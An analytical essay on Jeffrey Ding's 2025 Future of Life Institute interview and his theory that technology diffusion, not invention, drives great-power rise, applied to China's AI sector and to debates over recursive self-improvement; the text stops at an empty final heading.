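# Jeffrey Ding on China's AI strategy and technology diffusion: the 2025 Future of Life Institute Podcast interview

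## The interview and Ding's theory of technology and national power

The Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy* is an hour-long podcast episode in which Gus Docker interviews Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how the United States and China compete and cooperate over new technology. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, released it on 25 April 2025. Docker first asks whether the two countries are in an AI arms race. He then asks about Chinese attitudes to AI safety, how AI spreads through an economy, whether one country or company could monopolize advanced AI, what past industrial revolutions can teach, and Ding's translations of Chinese writing on AI.

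Most of Ding's answers rest on the idea that a country gains power less by inventing a technology first than by getting it into use everywhere. He entered the field in 2017 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and since 2018 he has written ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations from Chinese. Ding (2021), his Oxford doctoral thesis, sets out the theory, and his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* followed in 2024. According to *Research*, Ding's online list of publications, the book won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations. In October 2025, the journal *Asia Policy* published a set of reviews of the book, Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), to which Ding replied.

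### Diffusion and general-purpose technologies

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ding defined diffusion as "the spread of a technology across a population of users". The users of many inventions are in one industry, as with electric vehicles in transport. A general-purpose technology keeps improving and can be used in most sectors, so its potential users are the whole economy. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that this separates AI from electric vehicles or quantum technology. He gave EIG (2024), a Washington research group, the usual examples of general-purpose technologies: the steam engine, electricity and the computer, one for each of the three industrial revolutions. He calls AI only "potentially" the next one.

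Such a technology raises output only when much else changes with it. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one central engine through shafts and belts. Electricity raised output only after owners replaced that layout with a separate motor for each machine and utilities built central generating stations to supply the power.

Ding distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to introduce new technologies first, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread technologies through its economy wherever they came from. Docker objected that invention and spread happen together and reinforce each other. Ding agreed that they are hard to separate, and claimed only that some indicators reflect innovation more closely and others diffusion. He says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it spreads technology much less well than it invents it, and China is his main example.

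Diffusion should eventually raise productivity, the output an economy gets from its inputs. Economists measure it as output per worker or per hour, or as total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. Ding told Docker that if he could pick only one variable to judge a country's long-term power, he would pick productivity.

Compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, comes mostly from advanced chips. Ding said access to it was probably the most obvious difference between the American and Chinese AI industries. The United States has plenty, but China is short of it, partly because of the American export controls of October 2022 and partly because it has no chip designer like Nvidia. Even on compute, Ding's policy advice favours broad use. He told the podcaster Jordan Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that Washington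 should think about access for a wide range of universities and for small and medium businesses, whereas discussion of a national research cloud had focused on elite universities.

### From a new technology to a powerful state

Ding wants to replace leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the IMF's magazine, Wellisz (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing the theory. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, once summarized it by saying that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Drezner later reviewed Ding's book for *Asia Policy*, and Ding persuaded him on this point.

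Both accounts start with a breakthrough, but leading-sector theorists focus on the industry that forms around it, while Ding focuses on how many other industries could use it.

He also expects several countries to have the technology soon after it appears. Inventors in different countries pioneered the electric dynamo, the first industrial generator, at about the same time. A leading-sector theorist would expect the pioneer to dominate the new industry for a while and earn monopoly profits. Ding responded by citing a study by Andrews and colleagues, which he believed came from the OECD. As he described it, innovations now take less time to get from the pioneering country to a frontier firm in the next country, but more time to spread from a country's frontier firms to the rest of its economy. If that is right, a country now gains less from leading in invention than it used to and more from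 leading in adoption.

In Ding's theory, how widely a country adopts a technology depends on its skill infrastructure, the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers able to apply it. These engineers don't need to be brilliant, but there have to be many of them, and they have to work in unglamorous places. Ding described the contest to ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank on technology policy, as a decades-long effort to carry advances from top firms and universities to small businesses in Iowa, where he grew up. Under leading-sector theory, the right institutions would instead be those that keep the most valuable technologies from leaking abroad and train the very best experts.

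Ding told Schneider that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread and have the effect people expected of them. Schneider read him a passage by the historian Elting Morison about ironworkers who could have switched to steel in 1857 but held back because steel threatened the customs and ranks of their trade. Ding responded that this was a single industry, and that a general-purpose technology brings the same upheaval to every industry it reaches.

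Economic historians have studied the delay independently. In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer used the arrival of mechanised cotton spinning in France to examine one common explanation, that producers have to reorganise production before they benefit from a new technology. Their work makes the delay Ding describes more plausible, but it does not favour his theory over rival ones. Cotton was a clear example of a leading sector, so a long delay can also follow a narrow technology.

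Ding largely agrees with the older theory about the last step, in which economic leadership leads to military and political power. He calls economic power the most fungible kind because a government can convert it into the others. The United States became the leading economy before the First World War and then used its economic strength to arm itself and its allies in both world wars. Ding judges which country leads with a measure by Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, who multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head. Total GDP alone overrates populous countries with inefficient economies, and GDP per head alone would rank Switzerland as a great power.

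### Three industrial revolutions

Ding told Docker that when he turned to the economic historians, he found that Britain's advantage was a higher average level of technical literacy. Working people took night classes at mechanics' institutes and learned enough general mechanics to introduce iron machinery into one trade after another. Britain had no special advantage in geniuses, despite James Watt's place in the popular account of its rise, and France had also produced major inventions. The cotton mills feature in that account too, and cotton output surged after the spinning jenny and the water frame. But Wellisz reports from the book that textiles accounted for only a small portion of the later increases in productivity, industrial production and GDP per head.

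Between about 1870 and 1914, Germany had the leading chemists. As evidence, Ding pointed to its Nobel Prizes, though these began only in 1901, and to the Americans who went there for doctorates in chemistry. The United States was strong in machine tools and interchangeable parts. Its manufacturers applied the same methods to sewing machines, then bicycles, then many other products, and land-grant universities across the country trained mechanical engineers outside the elite institutions. Even in chemistry, the United States gained more from applying discoveries than Germany did from making them. In their review of Ding's book, the political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen identify the source of the American advantage as chemical engineering, which scaled up basic chemical processes across many industries.

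The second industrial revolution is a less clear test between the two theories than it seems, because leading-sector theory's prediction depends a good deal on which industries count as leading. Ding says leading-sector theorists favor Germany because of its chemical industry. But in Wellisz's summary, the same theory explains America's rise by its commanding position in chemicals, steel and motor vehicles.

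Japan is Ding's example of an expected change of leadership that never happened. In the 1980s Japanese firms took large shares of the market in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and Ding told Schneider about a late-1980s poll in which more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Japan reached about 90% of American total factor productivity, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed, but he also points to Japan's failure to keep up in using computers across its economy. It had too few software engineers to catch up, because it had built centres of excellence at certain universities without a wider set of institutions to support them. American universities, which were more decentralised, adapted faster and trained programmers in large numbers, many of them from abroad.

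Computers were slow to raise productivity in the United States too. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this Solow's paradox. The gains came in the 1990s boom, after firms had changed how they worked and people had learned new skills. Ding mentioned the paradox to Docker as a caution, because people at the height of the computer revolution could also have convinced themselves that sudden change was coming.

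Wei and Solingen think Japan is the book's best evidence, and they have a point. Britain and the United States both rose, and historians can credit each rise to any of several strengths. In Japan's case the two theories make different predictions, and leading-sector theory's prediction is wrong. But Japan is only one case, and its property crash makes the result harder to interpret.

Ding therefore adds a statistical chapter to the book, testing whether countries with stronger training in software engineering also computerise more, using a wide sample that goes beyond the great powers. Drezner counts both the quantitative evidence and the case studies as support for the thesis. The statistics address only the middle of the causal chain, the link from skills to adoption. Ding has only the three historical cases as evidence that adoption then makes a country a great power.

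### The reviewers' objections

Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but argues that the theory works only in hindsight. He writes that Ding has drawn "a distinction without a difference" unless someone can say in advance which technologies are general-purpose. If green technology turned out to spread more widely than AI, a government that had trained AI engineers would have built the wrong institutions.

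Ding replied that scholars have ways of spotting these technologies early. His main example is the economist Sergio Petralia, who takes all the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many different technological classes they fall into. A technology whose patents span more classes is considered more general-purpose. In *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017), Petralia had earlier used patent data to characterise such technologies, focusing on electrical and electronic technology from 1860 to 1930. An analyst could apply this method to AI today, but the 2017 study demonstrated it on a technology already known to have succeeded.

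Ding's own history also gives Drezner some support. The standard list of general-purpose technologies is steam, electricity and the computer, but Ding's first two cases rely mainly on mechanisation and interchangeable manufacturing. Electricity hardly features in his account of how America overtook Britain, presumably because it came too late. By Wellisz's account, industry was not widely electrified until decades after the generator of 1871. A forecaster in 1870 who fully accepted Ding's theory would still have had to guess which technology to train people for.

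Wei and Solingen raise a related worry about skill infrastructure. They want to know which arrangements work before the outcome is known, "rather than asserting success because diffusion happened". Ding concedes that he does not specify this. He says the arrangements have changed with every revolution, from night lectures to computer science degrees, but have always served to broaden the engineering knowledge a technology needs. If skill infrastructure is defined by that function, however, any country where the technology spread will seem to have had it. The statistical chapter partly guards against this, because there Ding has to measure training separately from computer use.

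Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics" because its governments face no trade-offs, even though any burst of productivity creates winners and losers who will fight over it. Ding mostly accepts this and offers a starting point for adding the politics. The benefits of diffusion are spread thinly over many people, while backing one key industry benefits a small group, who presumably lobby harder. He suggests that decentralised systems may cope better because they respond faster when the demand for skills shifts.

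Ding has less sympathy for the complaint that no politician will plan for a payoff decades away. He says the workforce programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act are investments of that kind, if the government carries them out in full. Leaders can also at least avoid the self-inflicted harm of turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he writes that his job was to find the answer, and that acting on it is the leaders' job.

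David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, has a simpler explanation for why Japan did not catch up with the United States, which is that it was too small. He compares 130 million Japanese in the 1990s with 350 million Americans, so Japan would have needed almost three times American GDP per head to match the American economy. The United States actually had between 250 and 285 million people in that decade, which makes it about twice. China has four times America's population, so by the same arithmetic it needs only a quarter of America's GDP per head.

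Ding answers that Kang is using the wrong measure. A China with a quarter of American GDP per head would match the United States in total GDP, but on Beckley's measure, which multiplies the two, it would score only a quarter as high. He argues that Japan was a serious challenger on Beckley's measure. In the first half of the 1990s, its GDP per head peaked at around 85% of the American figure and its total GDP reached 71%. China's total GDP is now around 65% of America's, and the gap in GDP per head is wider still.

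The two Japanese figures are inconsistent. A country with half of America's people and 85% of its GDP per head would have a little over 40% of its total GDP. The figure per head probably adjusts for price differences between the countries, while the total uses market exchange rates from when the yen was extremely strong. The 65% figure for China also uses market rates. Adjusted for prices, China's total GDP has exceeded America's for about a decade. The claim that China is further behind America than Japan was is therefore true of GDP per head on either basis, but true of total GDP only at market rates.

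Kang makes two more points that are harder to dismiss. The first is that Japan's stagnation had a lot to do with politics. Its economy grew by just under 1% a year between 1990 and 2019 while successive governments put off reform, and Kang thinks this delay explains more than any difference in the spread of computers. It is hard to tell from one country how much each contributed.

His other point draws on Ding's own book, which attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising total factor productivity. Market reforms and the movement of workers out of farming can also raise total factor productivity. Still, an economy that grew this way was probably also getting good at using other people's technology, which Ding thinks China does badly. Ding replied by citing the current gap in productivity levels and did not address the growth record.

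## Does China invent technology better than it spreads it?

Docker's objection that invention and spread are entangled matters most for Ding's claim about China, because that claim is about a gap between the two. Of Ding's indicators, the research budgets of a country's three biggest corporate spenders mostly reflect what its best firms can invent, while the share of its businesses that use cloud computing mostly reflects how far an existing technology has spread.

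A country can pioneer a technology and still be slow to spread it. The Soviet Union pioneered continuous casting, in which a mill pours molten steel into one unbroken strand instead of separate ingots. But Ding (2024) reports in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that in 1980 Soviet mills used the process for only 10.7% of their steel, while Japanese mills used it for 59%.

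A country can start using a technology late, or it can start early and never use it much, as the Soviet Union did with continuous casting. Ding told Docker that Western analysts overrated Soviet technology because they looked only at indicators of innovation. He thinks analysts of China now make the same mistake, though he considers China much better at diffusion than the Soviet Union was. The difference between starting early and using a technology widely is useful to remember when reading news about AI in China, because most of it is about who has started.

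### The ranking exercise

Ding's main evidence comes from the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, his 2023 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, he divided the 2020 index's indicators into innovation and diffusion groups. The innovation indicators include the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion indicators include links between businesses and universities.

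China's average rank on innovation was 13.8, close behind the United States at 11.9. Its average rank on diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Ding also checked the 2014 and 2017 editions, which guards against an unusual year but not against a fault in the index or in how he sorted it.

He found similar results elsewhere. The International Telecommunication Union scores countries on access to and use of information technology, and by Ding's account its 2017 report put China 83rd, 67 places below the United States. Many businesses would get their AI through cloud computing, and *China's AI Implementation Gap* cites an average cloud adoption rate of over 85% among American firms in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate.

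Size helps a country more on the innovation indicators than on the diffusion indicators. A country of 1.4 billion people is very likely to have three excellent universities and three enormous research budgets, whatever the rest of its economy looks like, but its size doesn't raise the share of its businesses that use a technology. This seems to matter, because the United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, though it isn't generally said to have a diffusion deficit. China's drop of 33 places is still more than twice as large.

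Averaging ranks creates a smaller problem, because a rank shows a country's position but not how far it is from the others. When thirty countries have nearly the same score, a trivial difference can lower a country's rank by almost thirty places.

In 2020 China ranked somewhere between 60th and 80th in the world by GDP per head, so its average rank of 47th on diffusion is better than its income would predict. China still has a deficit in Ding's sense, but for its income it is fairly good at spreading technology and exceptionally good at inventing it.

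The index also predates ChatGPT, and some of the related evidence is out of date. In 2023 Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. Since 2021 Chinese factories have installed more robots each year than the rest of the world combined.

Still, even diffusion indicators this rough are worth considering. Ding cites a study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos in which measures of how widely information about new products and processes had spread tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patenting did. He also cites an estimate that 93% of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

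### Why China might spread technology slowly

Part of Ding's explanation is that China is poorer. Less wealthy countries generally take longer to spread technology, so he treats China's successes with high-speed rail, mobile payments and food delivery apps as exceptions.

He also blames central control. Internet censorship and rules that keep data inside the country have made it hard for small Chinese businesses to use foreign cloud services. Large state-owned companies have hesitated to hand their data to any cloud provider. In April 2023, regulators drafted rules that would have made developers of language models verify the truth of their training data, which is extremely difficult for text from across the internet. They later relaxed some of these rules.

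High-speed rail doesn't fit this explanation well, since the state planned and built it. Central control may do little harm when the state is the main customer, but more when millions of businesses each decide what to buy. Mobile payments are easier to explain. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that restaurants and nail salons could plug into a platform like WeChat with little effort. Building a language model into a company's work, or robots into a production line, takes far more effort.

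The explanation closest to Ding's book is that China has too few engineers who can apply AI. Using data from 2020 and 2021, he counted 29 universities in China and 159 in the United States that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. He also reports that from 2015 to 2019, researchers at American companies and universities wrote more than twice as many AI papers together as their Chinese counterparts.

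The count of universities is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. In June 2026 Ding told UBS, the Swiss bank, that by a good-enough AI engineer he means someone who can take an open-source model, train it further on an industry's data and build a working demonstration for a particular company. A university can teach those skills without publishing at a leading conference. Publishing there is a measure of research, which Ding would normally count as innovation. China also approved an undergraduate major in AI in 2018, and universities quickly adopted it, so the supply of engineers has probably changed a good deal since he counted. Ding said in 2023 that it was too early to judge these efforts.

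### Chip controls and open models

When Docker asked how China makes up for its shortage of compute, Ding said the shortage itself partly pushes Chinese companies towards smaller, more efficient models. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, uses a design called mixture of experts, which runs only the most relevant parts of a model on a given piece of text. Alibaba uses it too, and one of its Qwen models has 235 billion parameters but activates only 22 billion at a time. Such models cost less to train and run.

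The difference in resources is large. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the commission to which Ding had testified, compares the biggest training runs of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI used about 33 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max. Chinese chips have not closed the gap. Practitioners at a Shanghai AI conference in 2026 said that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

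Ding thinks the shift to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, goes along with the shift to small ones. Luong counts 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. She leaves open whether China chose this path or was forced onto it. The government's 2017 AI plan encouraged open-source platforms five years before the export controls of October 2022, so the controls can't be the whole cause. Price competition is another cause. A cloud company employee quoted in Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* said that companies open their models for the same reason they cut prices, to gain market share.

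Open models should make diffusion easier, because a Chinese company can run one on its own machines, keep its data in-house and adapt the model without paying for a licence. The paid versions are also cheap. In January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens (the small chunks of text by which developers charge), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on a composite index of benchmarks, cost $4.81.

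But an open model is just as easy to download in Iowa as in Qinghai, the inland province Ding often uses as his example. Airbnb, an American company, runs customer service chatbots on Alibaba's Qwen. Luong's strongest figures, such as the more than 100,000 models built on Qwen, come from Hugging Face, a website used worldwide. They are good evidence that Chinese models have spread, but much weaker evidence that AI has spread through the Chinese economy.

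Docker pointed out that software can reach millions of users without anyone building a factory. Ding agreed that this should make AI spread faster than electricity did, but added that AI still needs complementary hardware. Chips that could run a 32-billion-parameter model on a phone or tablet get a lot of attention in the Chinese sources he reads.

### DeepSeek boxes and "AI Plus"

According to a Chinese think tank, 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek's models by early March 2025. In ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, Ding translated an article by the technology outlet Leiphone, which reported that many of these deployments involved state-owned companies and local governments buying an "all-in-one machine", hardware with the model already installed.

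Leiphone's reporter asked vendors about repeat sales, and only one leading vendor reported any, of two machines to a research institute. Inquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten since April. Large hospitals found that the boxes might not support enough users at once, and small hospitals' computer systems were too outdated to connect to them. Many early buyers mainly wanted to boast that they had adopted DeepSeek.

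This is the Soviet pattern of early use without depth, and it is the best AI-specific evidence for Ding's claim. But the data cover only one product over a few months, and would leave out any company that downloaded DeepSeek's model onto its own servers.

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, made diffusion an explicit national goal. Its "AI Plus" plan, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), covers nearly every part of the economy and society. Its main target is for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A follow-up plan for industry, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, commits the government to selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

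Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with legal or policy backgrounds, what the percentages referred to, and got different answers. He considers the targets close to impossible to hit and, as written, impossible to measure. He thinks they matter mainly as a signal to local officials that doing something about AI will earn them promotion, and to companies about where subsidies will go. Sheehan saw this work after similar plans in 2015 and 2017, when money was plentiful.

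Money is now short. Local government revenue has fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to about 19%, and investment in Chinese AI companies fell from around $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. But Sheehan notes that the richest regions, where adoption would start, have suffered least, and that the plan gives officials political cover to experiment. He still leans towards expecting little from the plan.

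Yet Sheehan rejects Ding's larger thesis. He thinks that over twenty years China has done "a pretty amazing job" of using diffusion to move into more valuable industries. His doubts are about the government using its usual methods at a bad time for the economy. If he is right, a disappointing result for "AI Plus" would be weak evidence that China has a lasting diffusion deficit.

### Counting users in both countries

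Generative AI use has grown quickly in China. China Innovation Watch, a business newsletter, cites an official survey showing that 602 million people in China had used a generative AI product in the six months to December 2025. That was 42.8% of the population, up from 17.6% a year earlier. The newsletter concludes that China is still behind the United States, where the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put adoption at 54.6%.

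The two figures aren't comparable, because the American one covers only working-age adults and the Chinese one covers everyone, including infants and the very old. China has roughly 900 million people between 18 and 64. If four in five of its AI users are in that age range, the Chinese rate for working-age adults would be about 53%, nearly the same as the American rate. Four in five is a guess, but any plausible share makes the gap much smaller than it looks.

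Other counts favour the United States. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports that the top Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, but warns that many people download open models and run them privately, where nobody can count them. American chatbots also have customers all over the world, so their popularity is weak evidence of diffusion within the United States.

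Figures for businesses are less reliable. China Innovation Watch reports that the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in one year. Hardly any technology has spread through factories that fast, so much of the rise probably comes from companies that are only trying AI out or claiming to. Ding told UBS that he would ignore surveys in which 90% of businesses say they use AI, because respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. He would rather look at job advertisements for AI engineers or at how many tokens different industries use.

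Joe Ngai, who chairs McKinsey's offices in Greater China, said in Caixin's *McKinsey's China Chief Explains Why Some Businesses Haven't Reaped the Benefits* (2026) that Chinese companies are the most active in adopting AI but struggle to get business results from it. This resembles the diffusion deficit Ding describes, but Chinese companies may just be having the same trouble as companies elsewhere. By Ngai's figures, about 90% of companies worldwide are experimenting with AI, but only about 40% get a financial return, and for most of those the return is under 5% of operating profit.

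### The case for Chinese strength in deployment

Some analysts disagree with Ding and think China spreads technology better than it invents it. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) accepts his premise that deployment decides who gains from AI, and concludes that China may already be years ahead, with AI at work in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. In *China Is Running Multiple AI Races*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and integrating AI into physical products, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing artificial general intelligence.

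Luong describes two feedback loops that could build such a strength. In the digital loop, developers download open models, improve them and share the results. In the factory loop, a manufacturer trains a small vision model to spot defects, the cameras on its production line generate data that rivals cannot find on the internet, and those data improve the next model. Neither loop requires the most advanced chips, so American export controls barely affect them.

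The mechanism is plausible, and China's manufacturing base gives it more places to operate than any other country has. But Luong's evidence that it already works on a large scale is thin. Her main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. She also reports obstacles. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Data centres in the regions that offered them cheap electricity were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity, which suggests that demand there had not kept up with construction.

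If Luong is right about the second loop, Docker's objection becomes harder to answer. Ding can sort indicators into two groups, but in Luong's account wide use produces the data behind the next inventions. If so, a country could not stay excellent at inventing AI and poor at spreading it for long.

Ding has not withdrawn the claim. He told UBS in June 2026 that it would be "very surprising" for China to lead in spreading AI, and pointed again to cloud computing and to how few Chinese companies keep basic business records digitally. He also emphasized spending more than before. Luong cites estimates that America's four largest cloud and internet companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though another estimate put the Chinese total at up to $98 billion. Ding thinks weak demand may be the most important reason for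 the gap, since Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models.

However, low spending on subscriptions is an ambiguous sign of how widely AI is used in China, because a company can run a good open model without subscribing. ChinAI's Leiphone article links the reluctance to pay to years of software piracy, and people who pirate software still use it.

Ding's view of the United States is what has changed most since 2023. He told Congress's commission that year that the American lead should endure and that doing nothing was sometimes a defensible policy. By September 2025, in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he was proposing a national strategy for spreading AI. A few months later, in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he gave the Trump administration some credit for recognising slow adoption as the bottleneck, but compared its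 efforts to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds out. He mainly objects to restrictions on foreign students and cuts to the universities and community colleges that train engineers. He still thinks the United States has "a much larger margin to fail".

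## Could an early lead in advanced AI be decisive?

Ding's view that the United States has a large margin to fail assumes a long contest. If a country could win within a year or two by building the most capable AI first, the number of small firms in Qinghai using cloud computing would hardly matter. Docker raised this possibility with Ding, using a phrase from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

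In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at ten or more times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argues that if China cannot get the millions of chips such a system needs, only the United States and its allies will have one, at least for a while. He adds that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

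Amodei offers this as a possibility, and he doesn't expect the geniuses to change everything overnight. In his 2024 essay, he discusses at length what would slow them down, including experiments that take a fixed amount of time and laws that take years to change. His view is closer to Ding's than the slogan suggests. But some people in Washington do think an early lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to overpower every rival. Ding doubts all four of the conditions this would require. A small lead would have to grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Rivals would have to be unable to catch up, the lead would have to turn into power quickly, and a single country or company would have to hold it.

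In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ding said that he is not a technical expert and takes the "outside view", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for predicting a case from similar past cases. Ding uses the three industrial revolutions as his past cases. People like Amodei can take the inside view and reason from what they see AI doing every day. Ding considers both approaches valid but speculative, though he suspects everyone likes to believe they live at the turning point of history.

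The outside view, which predicts AI's effects from similar past cases, is only as good as the choice of cases, and advanced AI might design its own successors, which steam engines could not do. Ding points to the computer revolution, when engineers used computers to design faster computers and productivity still took years to respond. But that work depended on human engineers, who could not be copied a million times as an AI system might be.

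Ding admits he may be wrong, and says he is certain only that people are bad at forecasting technology. He wants safety measures that would help however AI develops, and preparation for the worst cases.

### Does a small lead compound?

Ding said in April 2025 that scenarios of seamless self-improvement "make sense in Google Docs", and asked what empirical evidence there was for them. More evidence has since come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

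METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and results from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses. It falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

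METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, by contrast reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind head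 Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both of Google's statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI can do a growing share of the research without progress speeding up. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Google had reasons to sound calm in a safety report and to suggest rapid progress in an interview. METR's assessment is better evidence than either statement because it drew on internal data and METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it covers only that company.

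The assessment also measures a speed-up, but a decisive lead requires one that compounds. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A simplified calculation shows why that condition matters. Suppose the last doubling of research speed took a year. If the next doubling needs the same amount of progress in AI, researchers working twice as fast will get there in six months. The one after that will take three months, then six weeks, and in this calculation research speed grows without limit within a year. If each doubling instead needs twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes a year, which is still extremely fast but leaves rivals time to respond.

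A single doubling can't show which of these is happening. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats this as a reason for alarm, while allowing that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. Failing to see a bottleneck is weaker evidence than measuring how hard the next improvements are.

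Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress about twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, rather than what it has observed in current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

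The evidence now counts against Ding's dismissal of recursive self-improvement, since AI is probably speeding up AI research at one leading company. It is still unclear whether this will turn a small lead into an unbeatable one.

### Can rivals catch up?

Ding thinks a country with a small lead is fairly unlikely to improve so fast that its rival could never catch up. He expects other countries to "have their geniuses" too, just as several countries had the dynamo. Ideas also travel easily in this field. He told Docker that the Chinese technology accounts he follows on WeChat put every new development at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on their front pages, and that most top Chinese developers read English.

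In December 2026, the best publicly released Chinese models trail their American counterparts by some months. The true gap is larger because the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Even so, Chinese developers have stayed fairly close with far less compute. Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2's benchmark score within two months of that model's release.

China could stay six months behind the leading AI developers and still fall further behind in what its models can do. If those developers now make as much progress in one year as they used to make in two, as METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies, a six-month lag represents as much progress as a one-year lag used to.

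China's shortage of chips could also hurt it more than it has so far. An AI researcher needs chips for every hour it works, so if AI takes over most of the research, the country with more compute in effect has more researchers. This seems to be the most persuasive part of Amodei's case, and past industrial revolutions offer little guidance on it.

On the other hand, Chinese companies can use their own models, which are only months behind, for research. Anthropic evidently believes that competitors could also learn from its methods, since it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company whose lead was already self-sustaining would have less reason to withhold such information.

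### Does a lead turn into power?

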